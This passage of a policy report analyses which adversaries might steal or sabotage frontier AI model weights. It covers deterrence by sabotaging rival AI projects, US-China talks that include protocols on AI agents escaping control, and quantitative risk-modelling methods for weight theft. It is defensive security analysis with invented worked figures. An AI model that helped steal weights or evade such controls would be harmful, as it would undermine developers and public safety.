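Amodei is ranking who could use AI to seize power, so a developer can't read his list as a ranking of who might steal its models. Democracies come second, for example, and Anthropic does not need to defend its model weights against most of them. The list supports planning for China first only if stolen models would bring the Chinese government much closer to the kind of control he fears. He also runs Anthropic, which gains when American policy holds back its Chinese competitors.

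He also worries about terrorism, and thinks that over a few years there is a serious risk of a major biological attack, which could kill millions. He is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but sees some chance of cooperation on preventing such attacks, since dictatorships do not want them either. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with him on this point, although their order of priorities is nearly the reverse of his.

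### Doubts about deterrence by sabotage

The case for starting with terrorists relies partly on MAIM, because great powers are a lesser worry only if something restrains them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
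- If so, China will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
- If that happens, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show that the theory can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not to hold.

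Delaney collects several objections from other critics. A nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, but an AI project grows gradually, so the United States could expand in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. China might fear American retaliation too much to act. Bombing another country's civilian data centres would be far outside normal practice. Among his replies, he points out that NATO does not say exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a member to shoot it down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

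Sabotage is also less certain than nuclear retaliation. Submarines can survive a first strike and fire back, whereas a company may repair a hacked data centre in weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that some attacks on training would leave few signs. But if a government blames a failed training run on a software bug, it will not learn that its rival is willing to attack.

MAIM is also a theory about deterring bids for dominance. Its ladder of attacks lists stealing weights as a form of covert sabotage, so great powers would go on stealing from each other, and developers would remain targets, even if the theory held perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this because they expect a great power to be more careful than a terrorist with what it steals.

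Theft might even calm the standoff, since, as Delaney notes, China would have less reason to attack the data centres if it were confident of stealing each new American model. He suggests that people who favour MAIM might avoid pursuing SL5, so that each side can see what the other is building and stop it with a cyberattack rather than missiles. Nevo recommends nearly the opposite. Developing the tools for SL5 without using them may not be a safe compromise, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could alarm a rival.

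North Korea also complicates the simple division between states, which threats can restrain, and terrorists, which they cannot. It has territory and a leadership to lose, yet years of sanctions and public accusations have not stopped its thefts. Chinese and Russian spying has continued despite similar accusations. Deterrence seems to depend at least as much on the act as on the actor. Governments avoid acts that could start a war, but steal because the punishment is usually mild. North Korea would probably be much more reluctant to release a pathogen than to copy an AI model.

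### The talks between Washington and Beijing

If great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, they could cooperate to do so. The US think tank Brookings and China's Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants from both countries. Kyle Chan, an American contributor, proposes common safety guidelines for models, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would stop attackers from choosing whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.

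The Chinese participants accept that the danger is real but describe it differently. Qi Haotian argues that the worst risks arise when capable models are used where institutions are weak. AI tools for biological design, for instance, are most dangerous where laboratories have poor oversight and materials cross borders easily. Qi wants small steps on specific problems and warns that broad limits on AI could hold back poorer countries.

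Zheng Lefeng calls non-state actors "the most unpredictable and least ignorable variable" in AI security, but doubts that the two countries can deal with them alone. Zheng argues that controls on nuclear weapons worked because governments could restrict scarce materials, whereas companies all over the world hold AI models and computing power, often beyond their governments' effective oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree and think that governments can control chips much as they control uranium. Zheng's argument is stronger for open-weight models, since sixteen rented chips are enough to hold one of the best of them. Tracking chips would work better against a group that wanted to train its own frontier model.

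Both governments have since taken up the idea. On 14 May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a vaguer commitment. In September, after a twelve-hour negotiating session, Bessent announced the "USA-China AI Dialogues" (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). He said the next step was to define protocols on AI agents that escape control and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

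President Trump and President Xi also agreed that month on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

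Semafor found that the argument in Washington over such talks does not follow party lines. Some supporters are wary of trusting China, and opponents think a dialogue could backfire. Supporters also disagree about how much to ask for. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. They say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, would instead seek agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI.

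MacCarthy and Schonander also would not press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about how Beijing would react. But almost all Chinese models are open, so talks that avoid the subject leave out the danger that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

The talks do little to protect a developer from China itself. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva security institute GCSP, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control as the four dangers on which governments are converging. Theft by a rival government is not on the list, which is unsurprising because the rivals themselves are negotiating. In the same month that Bessent announced the dialogues, American agencies accused six Chinese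 companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The two governments can cooperate against terrorists while their spies and companies carry on as before, so a developer shouldn't relax its defences against China because the talks are going well.

### Three factual questions

Much of the dispute comes down to three questions, and evidence can settle some of them better than others.

| Question | Answer that favours starting with terrorists | Answer that favours starting with China |
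|---|---|---|
| Whom do threats restrain? | Great powers, at least from using a model for mass killing | No state, where theft is concerned |
| How much harm would each do with a stolen model? | Terrorists could start a pandemic, while China would gain a few months | China could gain a lasting military advantage |
| What does the next step in security cost? | Years of delay and many of the best researchers | A modest slowdown and tens of billions of dollars |

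Accusations, sanctions and criminal charges have not stopped China, Russia or North Korea from hacking, so it is fairly clear that such measures would not reliably deter them from stealing a model. There is less public evidence about what a state would do with a stolen model that could help it kill on a large scale. Fear of retaliation has probably helped to prevent nuclear war, but Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iran, which had little ability to respond in kind. A state might therefore be careful with a stolen model only when its target could retaliate.

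Experiments can measure much of the harm that terrorists could do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlled trials of whether amateurs can make powerful biological or cyber weapons with AI's help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this with a harmless virus and found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. A larger trial with current models would be much more informative, though it still couldn't show how many people want to carry out such an attack.

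No experiment can show in advance whether a stolen model would give China a lasting advantage, but researchers can measure some of the factors that matter, such as how much faster AI makes AI research and how many advanced chips China has. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it had the same models, while Situational Awareness predicts that China could outbuild the United States. Chip counts could show within a few years which view is closer to the truth, but not how a government would behave if it believed it had overtaken its rival.

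Cost is the easiest of the three to settle. The current estimates are hard to compare because Hendrycks and colleagues' figure of several hundred billion dollars is for a data centre deep enough underground to survive missiles, while Nevo's tens of billions would pay for protection mainly against spies and saboteurs. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is only illustrative. A company could measure the slowdown by putting one research team under strict rules for six months, and building a pilot data centre would show the actual price. Both sides want at least SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic may not have fully reached, so the two companies can work towards it while the argument continues.

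It will be harder to learn whether SL5 would keep China out. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a crash security programme by private companies, and that only something like a government project could cut its chances below 10%. Nevo's quarterly exercises could expose a weak design, but if the testers failed to get in, China's best team might still succeed, since it might have more time and better tools.

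## Combining the adversaries in one model

A developer has to cover every adversary with one security budget, and it has to set that budget before the argument about terrorists and China is settled. Analysts combine the adversaries in four main ways. They can plan for the strongest one and expect the same defences to stop the rest, add up the expected loss from each, break attacks into steps and estimate each step, or treat security as a game in which attackers respond to defences. These methods need different information and can lead to opposite advice for the same company.

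### Planning for the strongest adversary

Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, a description of the intentions and capabilities of the attackers that a protected site must be able to withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments on how to write one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The description for a power station might specify the number of attackers, their weapons and computer skills, and whether an employee helps them. Engineers then design the fences, guard force and networks to defeat that group. An equivalent for AI might specify an operation at the top of RAND's OC4, helped by one recruited employee.

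This method needs no probabilities, because the analyst judges only what the adversary can do. The IAEA fact sheet *Design Basis Threat* adds that the method makes protection effective "without being overdesigned" and gives a country one consistent standard for all its sites. A government could set a similar standard for frontier AI developers, so that no company could gain an advantage by spending less on security.

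Even in nuclear security, American regulations do not require a reactor's owner to protect against attack by a foreign government that is an enemy of the United States. The owner must defend against a specified adversary, called the design basis threat, and the government is responsible for defending against stronger ones. An AI developer that planned for the strongest adversary in the world would be attempting more than reactor owners have to.

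Any fixed standard can fail in two ways, as the levees of New Orleans did during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Engineers had designed them for hurricanes of a chosen severity. In some areas the water rose above the levees. In others the levees collapsed at water levels they should have held, because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had assumed, according to *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) by the National Research Council, which advised the US government. A developer could likewise face a stronger attacker than it planned for, or find that its defences do not work as designed.

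The method also leaves out how often each adversary attacks and what each defence costs, so a planner who follows it strictly will see no value in a cheap measure that stops hundreds of gangs but not a spy. The developer can also end up with what an IAEA official called "protection measures irrelevant to the threat", such as an isolated data centre when the attacker is a terrorist with a customer account.

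### Adding up expected loss

The expected loss from an adversary in a year is the number of attempts it makes (N), times the chance that each attempt succeeds (p), times the harm from a success (H). The total is the sum over all the adversaries:

L = Σ Nᵢ × pᵢ × Hᵢ

All the figures in the following example are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

| Adversary | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per theft | Thefts a year | Expected loss |
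|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 0.5 | 60% | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Rogue states | 1 | 20% | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Non-state groups | 20 | 1% | 80 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Total | | | | 0.7 | 56 |

Great powers account for just over half of the expected loss, although they make only one attempt every two years. If thefts happen independently at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^−r, where e is about 2.718. When r is 0.7, the chance is about 50%.

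The ranking is sensitive to the harm estimates. If a theft by a non-state group did harm of more than 150, that class would come first, because 0.2 × 150 = 30, even if the groups' skill and numbers stayed the same.

The method needs three numbers for each adversary, and for a real developer these would have to come from the uneven public evidence on each class. Companies already do similar calculations for ordinary cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature attempt to apply insurers' methods to cyber risk. A FAIR analyst estimates how often attacks happen, how likely they are to succeed and how much they cost, each as a range instead of a single figure.

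### Choosing between two upgrades

The developer in the example can buy one of two security upgrades. A basic upgrade tightens passwords and access rules. A full upgrade also isolates the servers that hold the weights and vets the staff who work on them. The figures are again invented.

| | No upgrade | Basic upgrade | Full upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Great powers' chance of success | 60% | 60% | 30% |
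| Rogue states' chance of success | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Non-state groups' chance of success | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | 56 | 40.7 | 20.7 |
| Loss removed | | 15.3 | 35.3 |
| Loss removed per unit of cost | | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The basic upgrade removes more loss per unit of cost, but if cost and loss are measured in the same units, the full upgrade is the better purchase, because it costs 7 more and removes another 20 of loss. The basic upgrade is better only if the developer can't afford the full one or could remove more than 20 of loss by spending the 7 on something else.

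The choice of upgrade depends heavily on whose harm the analyst counts. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm, the extra protection from the full upgrade is worth 4 to it but costs 7, so it will choose the basic upgrade. A ministry that counts all the harm will want the full one.

A planner who looks only at the strongest adversary would reject the basic upgrade because it leaves great powers a 60% chance of success, even though it removes more than a quarter of the total loss. This planner would also reject the full upgrade, which leaves them a 30% chance. If a fortified site costing 60 cut the three adversaries' chances to 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to 4.6, which is 16.1 lower than with the full upgrade, for an extra cost of 50. The planner would choose the fortified site, but the reduction in expected loss would justify the extra cost only if all the harms were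 more than three times as large as the table assumes.

### The trouble with threat × vulnerability × consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted much the same formula for terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance that an attack happens, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the harm if it does. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that methods based on the formula could misdirect spending on protecting American infrastructure. One reason is that the three terms are often correlated, and ignoring the correlation can reverse a ranking of risks.

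Suppose that for half the year the developer's best model is ordinary. The invented great power above then makes attempts at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a theft would do harm of 20. For the other half, the developer holds a breakthrough, the rate rises to 0.8, and a theft would do harm of 180. The chance of success is 60% throughout. The averages are still 0.5 attempts a year and harm of 100, so multiplying them by the chance of success still gives an expected loss of 30. Calculated separately, the two periods give annual rates of loss of 2.4 and 86.4, which average 44.4. Using the averages would therefore wrongly rank an adversary with an expected loss of 35 above the great power.

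The correlation is probably real, because thieves have the most reason to attack when a model is most valuable. An analyst can reduce the error by giving ordinary and breakthrough models separate rows in the table.

The National Research Council reviewed the department's methods in 2010 and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the formula works well for natural hazards such as floods, where engineers can estimate each term separately. They can use decades of records to estimate how often a river reaches a given height, the levee's design to judge whether it will hold, and the buildings behind it to estimate the damage. For terrorism, the Council called the formula "not an adequate calculation tool", because the terms depend on one another. A stronger fence, for example, may lead a terrorist to choose a different target.

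The National Research Council thought the three terms were a suitable way to think about risk, and recommended that the department keep them while recognising how complicated each one is for terrorism. It also conceded that analysts could in principle estimate the terms in a way that captures how they depend on one another, but not the feedback. For some of its grants, the department had halved the weight it gave to threat, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that priorities would depend less on guesses about terrorists.

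An AI developer can therefore reasonably start by calculating expected loss, as long as it does not assume that the number of attempts will stay the same after it changes its defences.

### Breaking an attack into steps

A single figure, such as a 60% chance of success, is little help in deciding where to put a new defence. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with accidents. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of tree diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Its analysts split an accident into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the estimates. An attack tree applies this method to a break-in, with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible steps branching out below.

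If the attacker has to complete every step, the analyst multiplies the chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier steps have succeeded. If the attacker can try several independent routes and needs only one to work, the formula is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a gang can get into a developer's network by tricking an employee (a 30% chance) or through a contractor (20%). These figures are invented too. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The gang then has a 40% chance of reaching the servers that hold the weights and a 50% chance of copying the file out, so its overall chance is 8.8%. Blocking the contractor route would lower this to 6%. Halving the chance of copying the file out would lower it to 4.4%. The defender gains more here by strengthening a step that the gang can't avoid than by blocking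 one of its two routes in.

The main danger of an attack tree is that it omits a route nobody thought of, which makes the estimate too low. Multiplying the average success rates for each step can also make the estimate too low when attackers who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who complete each of three steps 80% of the time, and half are novices who complete each step 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, which multiplies to 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 26%, because experts complete all three steps 51% of the time and novices less than 1% of the time.

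A Bayesian network can handle this. It is a diagram in which arrows connect the variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. In this example, the attacker's skill would point to all three steps. The chance of any combination of outcomes is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | the variables pointing to xᵢ)

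A network also lets the defender learn during an attack. If an intruder completes the first step, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 80%, by Bayes' rule. Its chance of completing the remaining two steps is then 52%, not the 25% that the average success rates imply. A security team that detected the completed first step would have good reason to respond faster.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's cyber abilities become intolerably risky. They favour these networks because analysts can use them to combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and to trace a bad outcome back to its likely causes. Other industries have used them where data are scarce, for example to predict ship collisions.

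The networks take a lot of work to build and maintain, however. A variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it. In the same paper, Jackson and colleagues accept that data on AI-enabled attacks are thin and partly biased, and that someone must keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. They expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions. Among other checks, they propose testing whether a network would have predicted a campaign such as GTG-1002 from the information available beforehand.

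### Two models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the harm that attackers do to ordinary organisations with AI's help. This is not the same as modelling theft from a developer, but it bears on how much harm a thief could do. The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the French non-profit SaferAI. It splits the first term of the expected-loss formula in two:

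Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers built nine scenarios, from phishing by OC1 amateurs to espionage by OC5 states. They divided each attack into the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting in and moving between machines. They decided against more detailed attack trees because no single company's network is typical and there are too many branches to estimate. They used past incidents to estimate the risk without AI, then asked how much each number would change if attackers had AI models of a given ability, measured on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

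The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions in a structured survey for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates, each with a range, in each round for that scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented experts. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a value from each range many thousands of times to show the spread of possible totals.

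AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and most in amateur phishing. The increases showed no clear pattern by attackers' skill, and none of the four factors consistently drove them. The estimated risk fell for espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall was an artefact of the AI model giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had used for the case without AI, which lowered the averages.

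The human experts and the AI model could be compared on only one scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the AI model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI model's. The eight scenarios that rely on the AI model may therefore understate the risk considerably.

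The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards on the AI and that defenders would not respond. Their figures for the best available AI date from October 2025, and by July 2026 leading models were solving about 93% of Cybench. Their second setting, for an AI that could solve every task in both tests, is therefore now more relevant. The estimated risk in that setting was significantly higher.

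*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates expected loss across all levels of attacker. It divides the estimated $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime worldwide among ten types of attack, then estimates how much public access to a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview would add. The estimated increase is $67.9 billion a year. Low-skill attacks such as phishing and simple ransomware account for 73% of the increase, and attacks by the two most capable classes of attacker account for well under 1%.

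That split is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the ten starting figures to add up to $500 billion. They say the dominance of low-skill attackers is a modelling choice. The calculation also applies AI's higher success rate only to new attempts. If the gangs that already attack large companies with ransomware also raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, that line alone would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion.

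They also estimated capable criminal groups' chance of success in two ways and got very different answers. They used 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten trials. Multiplying estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gave 8.4%. Using the lower figure would cut those groups' contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, though the total would fall only to about $52 billion. The choice of method therefore matters as much as the evidence when comparing the threat from amateurs with the threat from professionals.

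### Attackers who respond to defences

None of these calculations allows for an attacker who changes plans after seeing the defences. Game theory does. In a Stackelberg game, the usual form for security, the defender moves first by choosing its defences, and the attacker observes them and picks the best response. For a set of defences d that costs C(d), the defender works out the attacker's best response, a*(d), and chooses d to minimise:

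C(d) + L(d, a*(d))

Here L is the loss when the attacker responds in that way. Cox recommended two-level models like this one instead of the risk formula, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*.

The developer's choice between upgrades can change if the great power responds. The full upgrade halves the great power's chance of success, from 60% to 30%. If the great power wants the weights badly enough, it might double its attempts from 0.5 to 1 a year, and it would then steal a model as often as before. The expected loss with the full upgrade would be 35.7 instead of 20.7, and the full upgrade's advantage over the basic one would shrink from 20 to 5, less than its extra cost of 7. If the great power gave up instead, the expected loss with the full upgrade would be only 5.7.

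Which response is more likely depends on how much the state stands to lose by making an attempt, including through the risk of exposure. Suppose the weights are worth 100 to the state and any attempt loses it 20. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. Cutting the chance from 60% to 30% would not deter it, but a further cut to 19% would. Each percentage point counts equally in a sum of expected losses, but in a game the few points around the state's threshold can matter more than all the rest.

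Attackers can also gather information before they choose. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a terrorist can attack one of two cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success in city A and 60% in city B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both cities lightly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000.

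The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker will know, which the risk formula leaves out. A conventional analysis puts all the protection in City B because it looks like the obvious target. That is the right choice if the terrorist can learn little beforehand. But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it would not, protecting both cities would save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 from protecting only B.

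Ezell and colleagues defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and saw no fundamental difference between estimating the chance of an attack and the chance of a flood. Brown and Cox replied that an attacker can read the estimate. If a terrorist avoids whatever the defender ranks as most likely, publishing the ranking makes it wrong. Their reply is convincing where attackers study a particular defender, as an intelligence service would, but it matters much less for a gang that sends the same email to thousands of companies.

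Game-theoretic models need information that defenders rarely have, such as what the attacker wants, what it knows and what it would lose by failing. Some analysts estimate the defender's payoffs from past incidents. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) sets up a Stackelberg game in which the defender's payoff comes from a FAIR simulation of the 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts. In 10,000 runs, the average annual loss was $92.58 million, and 95% of the runs were below $122.03 million. MGM had put the cost at about $100 million, so the simulation mostly reproduces the loss it was fitted to. The small spread around one known loss is also little help in estimating losses from a different kind of attack.

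Brown and Cox suggest a method for defenders who don't know the attacker's probabilities. The defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what it knows, works out the worst expected loss for each defence, and chooses the defence whose worst case is least bad. For the developer, the worst case for the full upgrade might be the doubled attempts, with a loss of 35.7 and a cost of 10, or 45.7 in total. If nobody responds to the basic upgrade, it has a loss of 40.7 and a cost of 3, or 43.7 in total. The basic upgrade is therefore slightly better, but only if the list of responses is complete. The rule is cautious, and a defender who allows for every conceivable response will end up planning for the strongest adversary again.

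### Why harm after theft decides the ranking

In the invented example, the three classes steal models at similar rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 times a year. The rates are close partly by design, but they may also be close in practice, since adversaries that attack often tend to succeed rarely. When the rates are close, the ranking of the classes depends on the harm from each theft.

Harm is also the hardest number to estimate. A developer can count some attempts in its own logs and estimate the chance of success by paying experts to attack its systems, but it has no similar way to measure what a thief would do with the model.

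*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is one of the few starting points for a combined model. By its estimates, a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds less than $10 million a year to the harm from cybercrime if its developer keeps it for internal use, and $135.8 billion a year if anyone can download it. A thief who published the weights would raise the annual harm from the first figure to the second. If a comparable open-weight model came out five months later, the theft would cause about $57 billion in harm. But the higher annual figure ranges from $27 billion to $272 billion, depending on the estimate of what cybercrime costs today, and it relies on the assumption, without direct evidence, that publishing a model does exactly twice the harm of selling access to it. It also covers only cybercrime, not the different kinds of harm that a state could do by using the model in secret or a terrorist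 by using it to make a weapon.

Even established fields live with wide ranges. The National Research Council noted that estimates in mature risk assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Suppose an analyst thinks that each harm in the example could be ten times lower or ten times higher than the figure in the table:

| Adversary | Range of harm | Range of expected loss |
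|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 10 to 1,000 | 3 to 300 |
| Rogue states | 5 to 500 | 1 to 100 |
| Non-state groups | 8 to 800 | 1.6 to 160 |

The three ranges of expected loss overlap almost entirely. If they cover 90% of the possibilities, the harms vary independently, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the loss from non-state groups exceeds that from great powers about 38% of the time. Readers could not infer this from the single figures of 30 and 16. Uncertainties that raise or lower all the harms together matter less for the ranking. For example, if the stolen model is half as dangerous as assumed in everyone's hands, every expected loss halves and the order stays the same.

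Using single figures can also make the total too low. An expert who estimates the harm at 100 may be describing a typical case, but a few extreme cases pull the average up. On the same assumptions, if the median is 100, the average is about 270. The SaferAI researchers expect damage per attack to be skewed in this way, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

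The developer can sometimes choose between upgrades even when the estimates have wide ranges. The extra 7 for the full upgrade is worthwhile unless all the harms are less than about a third of the figures in the table, provided that great powers don't step up their attempts. The harm done by non-state groups doesn't affect the choice, since both upgrades cut those groups' chance of success to 0.2%. As Brown and Cox point out, information that cannot change a decision has no value to the decision-maker. This developer would benefit more from a study of how a great power responds to better security than from a precise estimate of what terrorists could do with its model, even though that estimate could change which adversary ranks first.

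## How adversaries feed one another and how the ranking changes over time

The expected-loss table in the previous section adds up the losses from the three classes of adversary as if each acted alone, so its total is too low. A thief can sell, lose or publish a stolen model, so one theft can give several adversaries the same model. Hacking tools, stolen passwords and money also move between the classes, making the recipients stronger attackers.

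### From the NSA to WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools that it said belonged to the NSA. Few people bid, and on 14 April 2017 the group published some of the most powerful tools for anyone to download. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The NSA did not confirm that the tools were its own, but IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reported that the agency had told Microsoft about the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaws that the tools exploited in March, a month before the tools came out.

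The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without a password. By 25 April more than 200,000 machines carried DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same collection, according to the Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017). After the Shadow Brokers released a tool for attacking Cisco equipment, somebody adapted it to work on newer versions, according to De Tomas Colatin in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

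On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It disabled about 300,000 computers, including those of hospitals and post offices, according to Fortune (2017). Marcus Hutchins stopped it within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated the cost at about $4 billion, although victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Criminals were also selling other tools from the same collection on underground forums, Fortune reported.

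NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence officers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, according to American prosecutors, who charged them in 2020. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It spread far beyond Ukraine and cost the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck hundreds of millions of dollars each. The usual estimate of the total damage, more than $10 billion, comes from the White House and is very rough. Russia denies responsibility.

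The leak does not explain all of that loss, because NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach computers that already had Microsoft's fix. Even so, within eleven weeks of their publication, tools built by one great power had helped a rogue state, criminals and another great power. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. An analyst in 2016 who considered only what the original thief might do with the tools would have missed most of the harm.

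According to Fortune, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws, and American officials replied that they disclose most of the flaws they find. Each computer that installed Microsoft's fix was safe from EternalBlue. A leaked AI model would be harder to deal with in one respect, because whoever obtained it could keep using it to find new flaws.

### Contractors, protected criminals and fronts

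The same kinds of transfer continue today, partly because governments use private hackers, such as the Chinese companies linked to Salt Typhoon and the Chinese contractor i-Soon. In March 2025, American prosecutors alleged that i-Soon charged government agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A year earlier, somebody had published hundreds of i-Soon's internal files online. A model stolen by a state's best hackers could leak too if the state gave a copy to a careless contractor.

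Some governments protect criminals and sometimes use them. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had given Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, hacking and spying tasks against NATO countries before 2019. State hackers also commit crimes. In August 2024 the FBI and CISA described Iranian hackers who worked for their government and also sold access to ransomware gangs. The FBI thought the government had probably not approved the sales, because the hackers worried that officials were monitoring their cryptocurrency payments. These hackers might sell a stolen model in the same way, without their government's approval.

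Front groups make it harder to tell the classes of adversary apart. Iran's intelligence ministry operates under the name Handala, and American prosecutors said in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence had founded and directed CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, which presented itself as a group of patriotic volunteers.

North Korea also relies on organised crime to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Much of that help comes from Chinese-speaking laundering networks that also serve fraudsters. In May 2025 the US Treasury accused Huione Group, a Cambodian company, of laundering at least $4 billion in criminal money, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. The $37 million is a tiny part of what North Korea has stolen, but it shows that the country's hackers already deal with people who could find buyers for a stolen file.

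The three classes still help an analyst judge which adversaries threats might deter, but they work badly when treated as entirely separate. An analyst can keep them by recording separately who gives the orders, who does the work and who could end up with what is taken. For i-Soon, these would be a ministry, a private company and, after a leak, anybody. The six attributes that Zhang proposes help describe whoever does the work, because they cover what a group can do regardless of who employs it.

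### Adding leaks to the worked example

The worked example can include leaks with one more number for each thief, q, the chance that a copy it steals reaches non-state groups. The expected loss from adversary i becomes:

Lᵢ = Nᵢ × pᵢ × (Hᵢ + qᵢ × Hₙ)

Here Hₙ is the harm that non-state groups would do with the model, set at 80 in this example. Suppose q is 0.2 for a great power and 0.5 for a rogue state. A theft by a great power then does harm of 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 116, so at 0.3 thefts a year the expected loss is 34.8 a year. A theft by a rogue state does harm of 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, so at 0.2 thefts a year the expected loss is 18 a year.

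| Adversary | No leaks | Leaks | Leaks, and AI triples non-state groups' success |
|---|---|---|---|
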